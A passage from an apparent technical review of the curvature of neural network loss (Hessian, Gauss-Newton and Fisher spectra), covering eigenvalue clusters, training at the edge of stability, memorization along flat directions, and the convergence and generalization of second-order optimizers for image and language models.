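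*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) proposes a different origin for the clusters. A small change to the architecture, the data distribution or the measure of distance between weights gives a nearby reference network whose Hessian is highly symmetric, so many of its eigenvalues are equal or zero. Undoing the change breaks the symmetry and splits these eigenvalues into the observed clusters and outliers. Arjevani works this out in detail for three-layer ReLU networks and obtains similar structure in the Gauss-Newton matrix. The two accounts are compatible, since balanced classes are themselves a kind of symmetry.

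### Data and depth in linear networks

Linear networks are simple enough for exact formulas after training. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, study the Gauss-Newton matrix for squared error in linear networks of any depth L. They assume whitened inputs and balanced layers, which share the same non-zero singular values. Each pair of singular values σ_i and σ_j then gives an eigenvalue proportional to

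(σ_i^(2L) - σ_j^(2L)) / (σ_i² - σ_j²),

or to Lσ^(2(L-1)) if both equal σ.

If the network fits its training labels exactly, the labels determine the singular values. For classification with inputs of variance 1, the largest eigenvalue is

L α^(1 - 1/L),

where α is the share of training examples in the largest class. With ten equal classes, it is 0.63 for two layers and 0.71 for four. If one class contains half of the examples, it rises to 1.41 and 2.38. The more unequal the classes, the sharper the solution, although a dataset with one dominant class should be easier to learn.

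Singh and colleagues tested the formula by dropping its assumptions one at a time. With a standard random initialization instead of balanced layers, the largest eigenvalue still grew with the class share, and this was roughly true for tanh networks too. With the original images instead of whitened ones, the relation no longer held at all. Real inputs are not naturally white, so the class shares alone do not predict the sharpness of a classifier.

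The eigenvalues can form separate clusters even when the data are balanced. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, prove that the Hessian of a trained linear network has two non-zero clusters even if the inputs are whitened and the non-zero singular values of the target are all equal. This agrees with the formula of Singh and colleagues. Suppose a network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs learns a target with ten singular values of 1 and 90 of zero. In the formula, a pair of singular values that are both 1 gives the eigenvalue L, a pair with one 1 and one zero gives 1, and a pair of zeros gives 0. There are therefore 100 eigenvalues of L and 1,800 of 1, and the rest are zero.

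The eigenvalues in the two clusters differ by a factor equal to the network's depth, which Deng and colleagues confirmed in simulations with two to seven layers. In a 12-layer network this is only a factor of 12, while the measured spectra of real networks span many orders of magnitude. The unequal variances and correlations of real inputs probably account for much more of the spread than depth does.

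### The spectrum of language models

The most detailed measurements in a transformer come from Meterez and colleagues, who trained their model with Adam on 3 billion tokens, using batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences. They measured the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Hessian. They also measured each after dividing it by Adam's scaling, because the rescaled matrix governs Adam's steps.

For the two smaller batch sizes, the spectrum has a head and a tail, with the break at about the vocabulary size of 8,192 tokens. Next-token prediction is classification with one class per token, so this matches the older finding of about one outlier per class. The eigenvectors in the head lie largely in the unembedding layer. For batches of 1,024, the head disappears from the rescaled matrix. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to Adam, whose scaling can remove the spread within the unembedding layer if the gradients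 contain little noise.

The tail follows a power law, with the i-th largest eigenvalue proportional to i^(-a), where a is about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian. Between the 100,000th and the 10-millionth eigenvalue, the Gauss-Newton spectrum falls by a factor of about 83. Batch size and Adam's scaling shift this curve up or down but don't change its shape, so a diagonal preconditioner does not flatten the tail. The tail's eigenvectors spread over all kinds of layers, roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each. Because a is close to 1 for the Gauss-Newton matrix, every tenfold range of i adds about the same amount to the trace, so the small eigenvalues together contribute substantially to it.

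The Hessian of a language model also has large negative eigenvalues. In the rescaled Hessian, these were as large in magnitude as the positive ones for batches of 64 and much larger for batches of 1,024. Their eigenvectors lie almost entirely in the weight matrices that feed the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is units that are almost never active, because Adam divides by the tiny past gradients of their weights. Granziol and Juarev also found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. They used only ten steps on short text excerpts and call the result indicative, since they do not know how OpenAI trained the model.

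Granziol and Juarev also tested whether the Hessian is close to block-diagonal, as layer-by-layer methods assume. They multiplied a random vector by the full Hessian of Qwen-0.6B and by its diagonal blocks, one for each of the 28 transformer layers. The average cosine similarity between the two results was 0.31, which implies that a diagonal block accounts for about a tenth of the summed squares of the entries in its rows. In a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, the average similarity was close to zero. These low similarities are a problem for methods that approximate the Hessian by its diagonal blocks. They are less clearly a problem for K-FAC, which approximates the Fisher matrix, because the blocks between layers can be very different there. None of these studies ran the same test on the Fisher matrix.

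### How the eigenvalues change during training

The trace of the Fisher matrix is the average squared length of the score, so it is easy to track during training. Jastrzębski and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (2021), found that with small learning rates the trace can become very large early in training, and that image classifiers in which this happened generalized poorly. Adding a penalty on the trace improved generalization, and it slowed learning on mislabelled examples more than on correctly labelled ones. The penalty result is stronger evidence than the correlation that a large trace harms generalization, because the penalty changes the trace directly. But the penalty also shortens the gradients of individual examples, so it may help for reasons unrelated to curvature.

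Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that under full-batch gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the sharpness) tends to rise to about 2/η, the stability limit for the learning rate η, and then fluctuate around that value. For η = 0.01, the limit is 200. The loss still falls over longer periods, though not at every step. One explanation is that the weights oscillate along the direction of highest curvature, which pushes them towards regions of lower curvature. The sharpness of a trained network therefore partly reflects its learning rate, and two networks trained at different rates can differ in sharpness just because of the rates.

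This is harder to test in language models, because they train on small batches with Adam. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026), Cai, Huang and colleagues replace the loss at a given point in training with its quadratic approximation and check whether training on the approximation diverges. It diverges at every learning rate because of the negative eigenvalues. For an eigenvalue of -1 and η = 0.01, the error grows by 1% per step, or about 21,000-fold after 1,000 steps. Training on the real loss remains stable because that loss cannot keep curving downwards.

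After removing the effect of the negative eigenvalues, Cai and colleagues found that most models, with up to 787 million parameters, trained close to the stability limit. In one run, the approximation was stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate. Models no longer trained close to the limit when the learning rate was small enough, for example after it decayed, or when the batch was too small.

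Meterez and colleagues dispute the finding about small batches. Cai and colleagues simulated at most 50 steps, which cover very few tokens when batches are small, so their simulations could miss slow instabilities. Noise can also lower the largest stable learning rate η. Suppose a loss has one parameter, with curvature 2 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest. The average curvature is 1, so full-batch gradient descent is stable up to η = 2. With one random example per step, the error is multiplied by 1 or by 1 - 2η, and its mean square shrinks only if η is below 1.

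Meterez and colleagues varied both the learning rate and the batch size, and ran each simulation for up to 10% of training. Most runs were within a factor of two of the limit at every batch size. For batches of 1 and 64, the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size mattered, as one would expect if noise sets the limit. For batches of 1,024, only the learning rate mattered. They had to exclude the 1% of text sequences with the most extreme curvature, because otherwise a single spike made nearly every simulation diverge.

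In classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly, the Fisher matrix can shrink late in training because the softmax output Fisher approaches zero as the predictions become certain. With ten classes, the output Fisher's largest eigenvalue is 0.1 when all classes have equal probability, 0.011 when one class has probability 0.99 and the others share the rest equally, and 0.0011 when that class has probability 0.999. The Jacobian usually grows with the weights, but the output Fisher shrinks exponentially with the gap between the logits, which eventually outweighs the Jacobian's growth. With Gaussian outputs, a perfect fit does not shrink the matrix.

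Language models never reach this stage on ordinary text, because the next word is rarely certain. Meterez and colleagues found little change in the spectra between the halfway point and the end of training. Their quadratic approximation also became more accurate later in training. For batches of 64, it was useless for prediction at the halfway point, but when they started at the 80% mark, it predicted the fall in the loss to within 10% for the next 5.2% of training.

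### Shared structure and memorized examples

The eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the directions in which a small change to the weights alters predictions for many inputs. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, argue that memorized text therefore corresponds to directions with small eigenvalues. A memorized example can be very sensitive to some weight direction, but that direction differs from one example to the next. If one input in 10,000 has curvature 100 along a direction and the others have none, the average curvature is 0.01, which is 100 times smaller than for a direction with a curvature of 1 on every input.

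They tested this on the language model OLMo-2 7B, using a K-FAC approximation of the Fisher matrix computed from about 20 million tokens with labels sampled from the model. In one layer, inputs from memorized passages had components 23% larger than those from ordinary text along the flattest half of the directions. Along the steepest tenth, the components from ordinary text were 26% larger.

Merullo and colleagues then deleted flat directions from the weights. In three layers, they kept the steepest pairs of eigenvectors of K-FAC's factors A and G that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the weights' components along all the others to zero. The edit reduced the share of a set of memorized training passages that the model completed word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of famous quotations, the share fell to 16.1%, compared with 60% for an earlier method that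 learns from examples which weights to delete. But the edit also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept on different kinds of task.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
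| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The edit harmed arithmetic more than reasoning. On one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also harmed recall of rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city hardly changed. Flat directions therefore contain knowledge that few inputs need, with text memorized verbatim as the extreme case.

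The curvature may not be essential to the edit's success in language models. Deleting the smallest singular values of the weight matrices, which requires no data, reduced recitation to 3.0% and 17.5% at a similar perplexity. In an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels, both edits cut the share of wrong labels the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, but the curvature edit recovered the true label for more of the mislabeled images (66.5% against 58.9%) and raised accuracy on new images more (from 67.0% to 71.7%, against 67.8%). Merullo and colleagues chose which layers to edit by testing on memorized data, so the method isn't fully unsupervised.

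### Exact Fisher matrices layer by layer

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the test with an exact Fisher matrix for each layer instead of K-FAC. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, until it classified every training image correctly. The noise images contain nothing to generalize from, so the network could only memorize them. The researchers then kept only the part of one layer's weights that lies along the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and left the other layers unchanged.

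In the first layer, about 45 eigenvectors were enough for almost full accuracy on CIFAR-10 training and test images, while accuracy on the noise images was below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on all three groups rose together as k increased, and the steepest 5% of directions contained nearly all the useful information. By the last layer, the network already treats the memorized images like any others, so one can remove them by editing the first layer but not the last.

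Bernstein and colleagues computed the share of inputs that contribute to each eigenvector, to see which images produce which eigenvalues. This share is 1 if all inputs contribute equally and 0.1 if only a tenth of them do. In the first layer, it fell about tenfold from the steepest directions to the flattest. CIFAR-10 images contributed most to the steepest directions, and noise images contributed most to the flattest.

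Mislabelled images are harder to separate. In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and again trained to perfect accuracy. Correctly and wrongly labelled images contributed to the first layer's spectrum in a constant ratio, from the steepest direction to the flattest. This is probably because the Fisher matrix is computed without the observed labels, and the mislabelled images are otherwise ordinary.

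When Bernstein and colleagues kept only the steepest directions in the first layer, the network predicted the true labels of the mislabelled images well above chance, although it had never seen those labels. In the third-to-last layer, the edit separated the two groups if they computed the Fisher matrix from correctly labelled images alone, but much less if they included the mislabelled ones. The same happened when they edited all the layers together. A clean separation thus required knowing which labels were wrong, which is usually unknown.

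They also edited the network for one image at a time, by deleting the steepest directions of that image's Fisher matrix. Deleting nine directions for a noise image lowered CIFAR-10 test accuracy only from 84.3% to 83.4%, but lowered accuracy on all the noise images from 100% to 75.6%. The memorized images therefore share some directions, so describing each example as having one private direction is too simple.

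Networks can also memorize tasks instead of examples. Bernstein and colleagues trained a three-block transformer on sequences of pairs (x, y), where y is a fixed linear function of x within each sequence. The network has to work out the function from the earlier pairs. If the training sequences use only a few different functions, the network first learns to handle new functions, then loses this ability as it memorizes the training set. Keeping only the steepest directions in the feed-forward layer of the second block restored about half of the lost ability but worsened performance on the memorized functions. The same edit in any other layer worsened performance on both new and memorized functions.

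A linear regression model shows when such edits should help. Each input has r informative features and d features of pure noise, and some training labels are wrong. With n examples, fitting the noise features adds an error of

d / (n - r - d - 1)

times the variance of the label noise, and deleting their weights after training removes it. With n = 1,000 and r = 10, the factor is 0.11 for d = 100 and 1.02 for d = 500. The edit cannot always tell the two kinds of feature apart, however. An informative feature mixes with the noise if its variance is below 1 + √(d/(n - r)), which is 1.32 for d = 100, and deleting flat directions then deletes useful information as well. If few labels are wrong, it is best to delete nothing.

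### What small eigenvalues show

A small eigenvalue means that small steps along its eigenvector barely change the model's predictions on the inputs used to compute the matrix. Predictions for other inputs may change a lot. For example, if a linear model's only training input is (1, 0), its second weight has eigenvalue zero, although it determines the prediction for the input (0, 1). Large steps may change the predictions even on the original inputs. The edits above delete whole components of the weights, which are large steps, so the Fisher matrix alone could not have guaranteed that they would be harmless.

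The size of the eigenvalues does not establish whether a network generalizes well. In the two-weight network with x = 1 and Gaussian outputs, the large eigenvalue is 13 for the weights (2, 3) and about 3,600 for (60, 0.1), yet both choices give the same function. Scaling up the last layer can also make a classifier flatter by making it more confident, without changing any of its decisions. For example, multiplying the last layer by 3 raises a logistic output of 2 to 6, which lowers p(1 - p) from 0.105 to 0.0025. The squared derivatives for the earlier layers' weights grow ninefold, so the Fisher information for those weights falls almost fivefold.

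The number of non-zero eigenvalues, or rank, can measure capacity in special cases. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* trains a network to imitate another of the same shape, and treats the rank of the Hessian at the exact solution, where it equals the Fisher matrix, as an effective number of parameters. This works for polynomial activations. For example, a network with ten inputs, 20 hidden units that square their input and one output has 220 weights, but its output is a quadratic form in the inputs, which has 55 coefficients, so the rank is at most 55. With the error function as activation, the matrix always had full rank in numerical tests, although many eigenvalues were tiny, so the rank equals the number of weights and gives no information about capacity.

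Small eigenvalues matter most late in training. The same paper shows that if the initial errors are equally large in all directions, the loss remaining after time t is proportional to the sum of λ exp(-2λt) over the eigenvalues. The largest terms come from eigenvalues near 1/(2t), a value that decreases as training continues.

In a real network, the errors differ between directions. Meterez and colleagues estimated how much loss could still be removed along each eigenvector of the Gauss-Newton matrix at the end of training. In the part of the tail that they could resolve, this amount fell only as i^(-0.1) to i^(-0.2), where i ranks the eigenvectors from largest to smallest eigenvalue. If it followed the middle of this range over the first 10 million directions, the 100,000 with the largest eigenvalues would account for only about 2% of the removable loss.

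## What training experiments show about speed and generalization

If most of the remaining reducible loss lies along flat directions, a method that corrects for curvature should train much faster than gradient descent. Researchers have proved that it does in very wide networks. In language models, the speedup is large with very large batches and small otherwise. Evidence on how well the resulting models predict new data is mixed.

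### The convergence rate in very wide networks

The proofs follow the network's outputs on the training set instead of its weights. As before, let e be the vector of a one-output network's errors on the N training inputs, and J the matrix of its output gradients. Under gradient descent with squared error, the errors along different eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel JJᵀ shrink at different rates. If the network has more weights than training examples, the natural gradient step with the pseudoinverse is

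δ = -η Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ e.

To first order, this changes the outputs by Jδ = -ηe. The kernel cancels, so each step multiplies every component of the error by 1 - η. In the earlier linear network with three weight layers, gradient descent corrects the average error over the inputs 11 times faster than the differences between inputs, while natural gradient descent corrects both at the same rate.

Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, prove that this argument holds for a whole training run under two conditions:

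- The rows of J are linearly independent at initialization. The gradient for the weights can then vanish only if every error is zero, so training cannot stop at a poor local minimum.
- J hardly changes within a region around the initial weights that is large enough to contain the entire run.

They show that both conditions hold with high probability for a wide two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer trains, provided that the inputs have length 1 and no two are parallel. The learning rate can then be a constant, and in the limit of infinite width a single step with rate 1 reaches zero training error. The corresponding bounds for gradient descent are worse by a factor of N/λ₀, where N is the number of training examples and λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel. However, the proof requires a width that grows as N⁴, which for 1,000 examples is on the order of 10^12 hidden units,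 ignoring constants.

In *Gram-Gauss-Newton Method*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2019) prove an even faster rate for similar networks. With a learning rate of 1, the error after each step is at most C/√M times the square of the previous error, for a constant C. The step removes all of the error to first order, so the remainder comes only from the network's curvature. The two-weight network with target 12 behaves similarly, with errors of 6, 1.28 and 0.03 on successive steps.

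The result for mini-batches is much weaker. A step that fits one batch exactly disturbs the fit on the others, and the guaranteed progress per pass through the data depends on λ₀ again, so the proofs establish a rate that does not depend on the kernel's eigenvalues only for full batches. The required width also rises to the order of N^18.

Cai and colleagues also tested a damped version on ordinary image networks with batches of 128. The tasks were to predict people's ages from 60,000 photographs and bone age from 12,611 X-rays. On both, the training loss fell much faster than with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whether measured by time or by passes through the data. On the X-rays, the test loss was also lower. They did not compare the method with Adam.

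### Which approximations keep this rate

A training step that uses an approximate Fisher matrix B changes the errors by -(η/N) J B⁻¹Jᵀe. Training keeps the fast rate if JB⁻¹Jᵀ/N is a multiple of the identity, αI, and a step with η = 1/α then reaches the minimum. Karakida and Osawa (2020), in *Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent*, check this condition for deep networks with squared error, in the limit of infinite width and zero damping.

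| Approximation | Does it keep the fast rate? |
|---|---|
| One block per layer | Yes, with the learning rate divided by the number of weight layers L |
| K-FAC | Yes, for one output and linearly independent inputs |
| Blocks for each layer and its neighbours | Not for 5, 8, 11 or so on weight layers |
| One block per unit | Yes, under the same conditions as K-FAC and an independence assumption about the random weights |
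| Quasi-diagonal and diagonal | No, though both beat gradient descent |

Separate layer blocks need the factor of 1/L because each layer's step alone would correct the whole error, so L layers together would correct it L times over. This is why the two-weight network overshot when both weights took their full steps.

Keeping more of the Fisher matrix in the approximation does not always improve training. Including the blocks that link neighbouring layers makes the approximation singular at certain depths, and in a simulation with five weight layers, training diverged as the damping approached zero. Martens and Grosse's tridiagonal version of K-FAC avoids this because it simplifies the inverse of the Fisher matrix instead of the matrix itself.

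If there are more examples than input features, K-FAC's convergence rate depends on how the inputs are distributed. Zhang and colleagues bound the rate in terms of the condition number of the inputs' covariance rather than the kernel's. Suitably transforming the inputs and then rescaling each to length 1 removes this dependence.

These theorems describe networks that stay close to their linear approximation at initialization, so their internal features barely change. In that limit, K-FAC and the exact natural gradient train equally fast. The theory therefore cannot explain why K-FAC outperformed the exact natural gradient in Benzing's experiments.

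### Gauss-Newton steps on language models

Natalie Abreu and colleagues tested nearly exact steps on real language models in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*. They trained models with the LLaMA architecture, with 45 and 150 million parameters, on the web-text dataset C4. Every run began after a warm-up with AdamW on 5% of the standard amount of data for its size, which is 3 billion tokens for the larger model. Each Gauss-Newton update then took three stages:

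1. They replaced the network with its linear approximation at the current weights, and the loss with its quadratic approximation. The minimum of this simpler problem is the Gauss-Newton step.
2. They approached that minimum by running Muon on the simpler problem, with a fresh small batch at each inner step. For the larger model, an inner batch had 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so an update on 240 million tokens took about 1,800 inner steps.
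3. They tried the full step and several fractions of it on the real model, and kept the one with the lowest loss. Training was not stable without this line search.

The experiments also included a layerwise version, which solves a separate problem for each layer and ignores the links between layers. The table shows how many updates the larger model needed to reach a validation loss of 3.25. Each method used batches so large that bigger ones would hardly have reduced the number of updates. The last column gives the batch size times the number of updates.

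| Method | Tokens per update | Updates | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
| Layerwise Gauss-Newton | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
| Muon | 40 million | about 860 | about 35 billion |

SOAP thus needed 5.4 times as many updates as full Gauss-Newton, Muon needed 16 times as many, and the layerwise version of Gauss-Newton needed only 1.4 times as many. SOAP needed 3.7 times as many updates as the layerwise version. Ignoring the links between layers therefore adds far fewer updates than SOAP's other simplifications, which include its Kronecker structure, its square root and its use of observed labels. The experiment does not show which of these matters most. The layerwise version needed smaller steps in the line search, as the factor of 1/L in Karakida and Osawa's theory suggests.

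Another variant kept the exact cross-entropy loss and linearized only the network. It performed about as well as Gauss-Newton, so the quadratic approximation of the loss does not limit the method. Abreu and colleagues suspect that solving the inner problem more accurately would help more. Starting each inner run from the previous solution improved the results, which suggests that Muon had not fully solved the inner problem.

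All the methods in the table used several times the standard amount of data. When every method had the same 3 billion tokens, Gauss-Newton and SOAP performed similarly with batches of up to 4 million tokens, and Gauss-Newton did better only with larger ones. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 updates. AdamW reached 3.4 with batches of 1.2 million tokens but ended above 4.4 with batches of 120 million.

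Increasing the batch size reduced the number of updates AdamW needed to reach a loss of 3.4 only up to about 4 million tokens. SOAP and Muon still needed slightly fewer updates as the batch size grew to 12 million, and Gauss-Newton was still improving at 40 million.

Gauss-Newton cannot use data more efficiently than its inner optimizer does. Muon with small batches, applied directly to the real model, trains on the same tokens without the errors of the linear approximation, so Abreu and colleagues treat Muon's result as the best their method could achieve. Gauss-Newton's advantage is that it takes far fewer updates to learn the same amount, which matters if many processors can share the work of each update.

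### Why the gains need large batches

Martens's bounds for averaged weights showed that preconditioning reduces the part of the excess loss that depends on the starting point, but not the part due to noise. Abreu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis of a noisy quadratic model of training, by Guodong Zhang and others, as a reason for testing large batches.

For a fixed number of examples, the noise term is the same at every batch size, because larger batches reduce the noise per update and the number of updates by the same factor. The starting-point term grows with the square of the batch size, because it depends only on the number of updates. The table applies the bounds to the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1, and gives the excess loss in millionths after one million examples.

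| Batch size | Updates | Gradient descent | Preconditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 51 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,001 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 500,001 | 51 |

Preconditioning makes no difference with single examples but reduces the excess loss more than 3,000-fold with batches of 1,000. It allows batches 100 times larger before the excess loss starts to rise, but it doesn't reduce the number of examples needed below what small batches need. The language-model results follow the same pattern, although the real loss is not quadratic and SOAP already corrects for part of the curvature.

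The problem affects mixture-of-experts models less because, as Khona and colleagues point out, each expert receives only a small share of the tokens in a batch. If a router sends each token to 6 of 512 experts, the average expert receives about 1.2 million tokens from a batch of 100 million. The shared layers process the whole batch, so a better optimizer matters most there.

### Training time

Fewer updates save time only if each one isn't too slow. Abreu and colleagues describe their implementation as roughly 1.5 times slower than standard training, but the running times they list imply a much larger gap. With the 150-million-parameter model and 3 billion tokens, AdamW, Muon and SOAP took 6 to 20 hours on one GPU, while Gauss-Newton took one to three days on four, or roughly 15 times as many GPU hours. They present the method as a measure of what is possible, not as a practical optimizer.

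The AlgoPerf competition measured how long 18 submitted optimizers took to reach a fixed validation target on each of eight tasks, using the same hardware (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating Neural Network Training*). In the main track, each team supplied one range of settings for all the tasks, and the organizers tried five settings from it. They repeated this five times and took the median of the best times from each round.

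A version of Shampoo won, training about 28% faster on average than the baseline NAdamW, a variant of AdamW with a different form of momentum. Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages weights instead of lowering the learning rate on a schedule, came second. The table shows the time each method took as a fraction of the time limit.

| Task | NAdamW baseline | Schedule-Free AdamW | Shampoo |
|---|---|---|---|
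| Click prediction | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| MRI reconstruction | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Image classification, ResNet | missed | missed | missed |
| Image classification, vision transformer | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Speech recognition, Conformer | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Speech recognition, DeepSpeech | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Molecular graphs | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Translation | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

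Shampoo was only about 2% faster on average than Schedule-Free AdamW, a diagonal method, and took more than twice as long on translation. It was the fastest entry on two of the eight tasks. Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute its win mainly to reliability, since it reached the target on seven tasks and also worked on modified versions of them. The two AdamW variants were too slow on a modified version of the molecular task, so their times on that task did not count towards their scores.

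The competition shows that a non-diagonal preconditioner can save time as well as updates. It did not test the natural gradient, because K-FAC was not entered and Shampoo uses the observed labels. The speedup was also much smaller than the 5.4-fold reduction in updates that Gauss-Newton achieved over SOAP.

Other researchers are trying to keep more of the exact matrix without the extra time. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues treat computing an update as a control problem, in which a change to one layer's weights affects the activations of all later layers. They learn a separate preconditioner for each layer, but choose them jointly by minimizing an objective that includes the links between layers. The optimizer reuses these preconditioners for many updates. They report faster training on image classification and translation, and often better test results, with only a modest increase in running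 time.

### How the preconditioner affects generalization

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples in many ways, and the preconditioner affects which of these solutions training reaches. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this for linear regression. Starting from zero, gradient descent finds the solution with the shortest weight vector. Natural gradient descent, with the Fisher matrix averaged over the whole input distribution, finds the solution whose outputs have the smallest mean square on new inputs.

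For example, suppose a model has two uncorrelated inputs with root-mean-square sizes of 10 and 1, and its only training example is x = (10, 1) with label 10. Gradient descent reaches the weights (0.99, 0.10), and natural gradient descent reaches (0.5, 5). Both fit the example exactly, but which predicts better depends on the true weights. The last row of the table shows the average error if the true weights are zero and the label is noise with variance 1.

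| True weights | Gradient descent, error on new inputs | Natural gradient, error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.02 | 50 |
| (0, 10) | 196 | 50 |
| (0, 0), noisy label | 0.98 | 0.5 |

Gradient descent fits the label using the large input, while natural gradient descent uses both inputs equally. Amari and colleagues prove general versions of these results for many examples and even more features. Natural gradient descent has the smallest error from label noise within a broad class of preconditioners. If the model cannot represent the true function, the part it misses acts much like extra noise, which also favours natural gradient descent. With clean labels, gradient descent does better if the true weights are about equally large in all directions, and natural gradient descent does better if they are concentrated on inputs that vary little.

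This difference disappears with the training-set Fisher. In linear regression, the steps of natural gradient descent then remain combinations of the training inputs, so it reaches the same solution as gradient descent by a different path. Karakida and Osawa find the same for exact natural gradient descent in infinitely wide networks. Approximations such as K-FAC lead to different solutions with comparable test accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues prove the same upper bound on test error for natural gradient descent as others had proved for gradient descent, but the actual errors may still differ.

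Amari and colleagues tested their predictions by training a small two-layer ReLU network to imitate a teacher network on MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. They estimated the Fisher matrix from 100,000 unlabelled images. As they added noise to the labels, the test error of gradient descent rose faster than that of natural gradient descent. Natural gradient descent also did better when the teacher was a larger network trained long enough to be hard to imitate. With fewer unlabelled images, its results moved closer to those of gradient descent.

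A preconditioner between the identity matrix (gradient descent) and the inverse Fisher matrix (natural gradient) can generalize better than either. Adding damping produces such a preconditioner, as does raising the inverse Fisher matrix to a power between 0 and 1, which Adam does for the diagonal with its square root. The damping and the power therefore affect generalization as well as stability. *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) reports better results on inputs from a changed distribution when the power emphasized the input directions that carry stable features and suppressed those that carry spurious ones.

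Preconditioning can also lower the test error sooner. For a class of kernel regression problems with N training examples, Amari and colleagues prove that a damped natural gradient reaches the best possible error rate in a number of steps proportional to log N, while gradient descent needs a power of N. If that power is 2/3, a million examples require about 14 steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. Both methods have to stop before they fit the noise.

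### Fitting each mini-batch too closely

*Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization* (Buffelli, McGowan and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence against training with exact curvature. The experiments used networks in which each layer's input can be recovered from its output. This makes it easy to compute the change in each layer's activations that would produce a desired change in the network's output, and then to solve for the weights. An exact Gauss-Newton step in such a network takes little more computation than a gradient step. The networks had 12 million weights for MNIST and 147 million for CIFAR-10.

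With a fixed set of 1,024 images, Gauss-Newton trained much faster than Adam and stochastic gradient descent, as the theory predicts. With the full datasets and batches of 1,024, it made good progress at first and then stalled, even on the training loss. On CIFAR-10, plain stochastic gradient descent eventually overtook it. Each Gauss-Newton step lowered the loss on its batch far more than a step of the other methods did, but the improvement didn't carry over to other batches.

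A model with one weight shows how this can happen. Suppose every input is 1, half of the labels are 0 and half are 1, and each batch has one example. A Gauss-Newton step with learning rate 1 sets the weight to the latest label. The weight therefore keeps jumping between 0 and 1, and the average loss is 0.25, twice the minimum of 0.125, which is reached at a weight of 0.5.

Buffelli and colleagues suggest instead that the network doesn't learn new features when trained with Gauss-Newton. The neural tangent kernel barely changed during this training, and the activations stayed similar to those at initialization, while Adam changed both. Stochastic gradient descent also left both almost unchanged, yet reached a lower loss than Gauss-Newton on CIFAR-10. A lack of feature learning may therefore explain why Gauss-Newton did worse than Adam, but not why it did worse than stochastic gradient descent.

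*Rethinking Gauss-Newton for learning over-parameterized models* (2023) compared Gauss-Newton with gradient descent in 720 runs on an artificial regression task whose target depends on only five combinations of the inputs. According to Buffelli and colleagues, that work found good generalization only with small learning rates. In their own deeper networks, Gauss-Newton generalized poorly even with smaller learning rates, with weight decay, or when started from a network already trained with Adam. Their experiment shows that undamped Gauss-Newton generalizes poorly with small batches, but it didn't test the damped method, because their method doesn't easily allow ordinary damping, which Martens considers essential.

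Batch size probably explains much of the contrast with the language-model results. A batch of 1,024 images with ten classes gives the network about 10,000 output values to fit, and 147 million weights can easily fit them all. Abreu and colleagues used up to 240 million tokens per update for 150 million weights, and their model had to predict a distribution over the whole vocabulary at each token, so no step could fit its batch exactly. Their line search also rejected steps that were too long.

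Overfitting is also less of a concern in language-model pretraining, which usually uses each token only once. Every batch is therefore new data, so an optimizer that lowers the training loss faster also lowers the loss on unseen text of the same kind faster.
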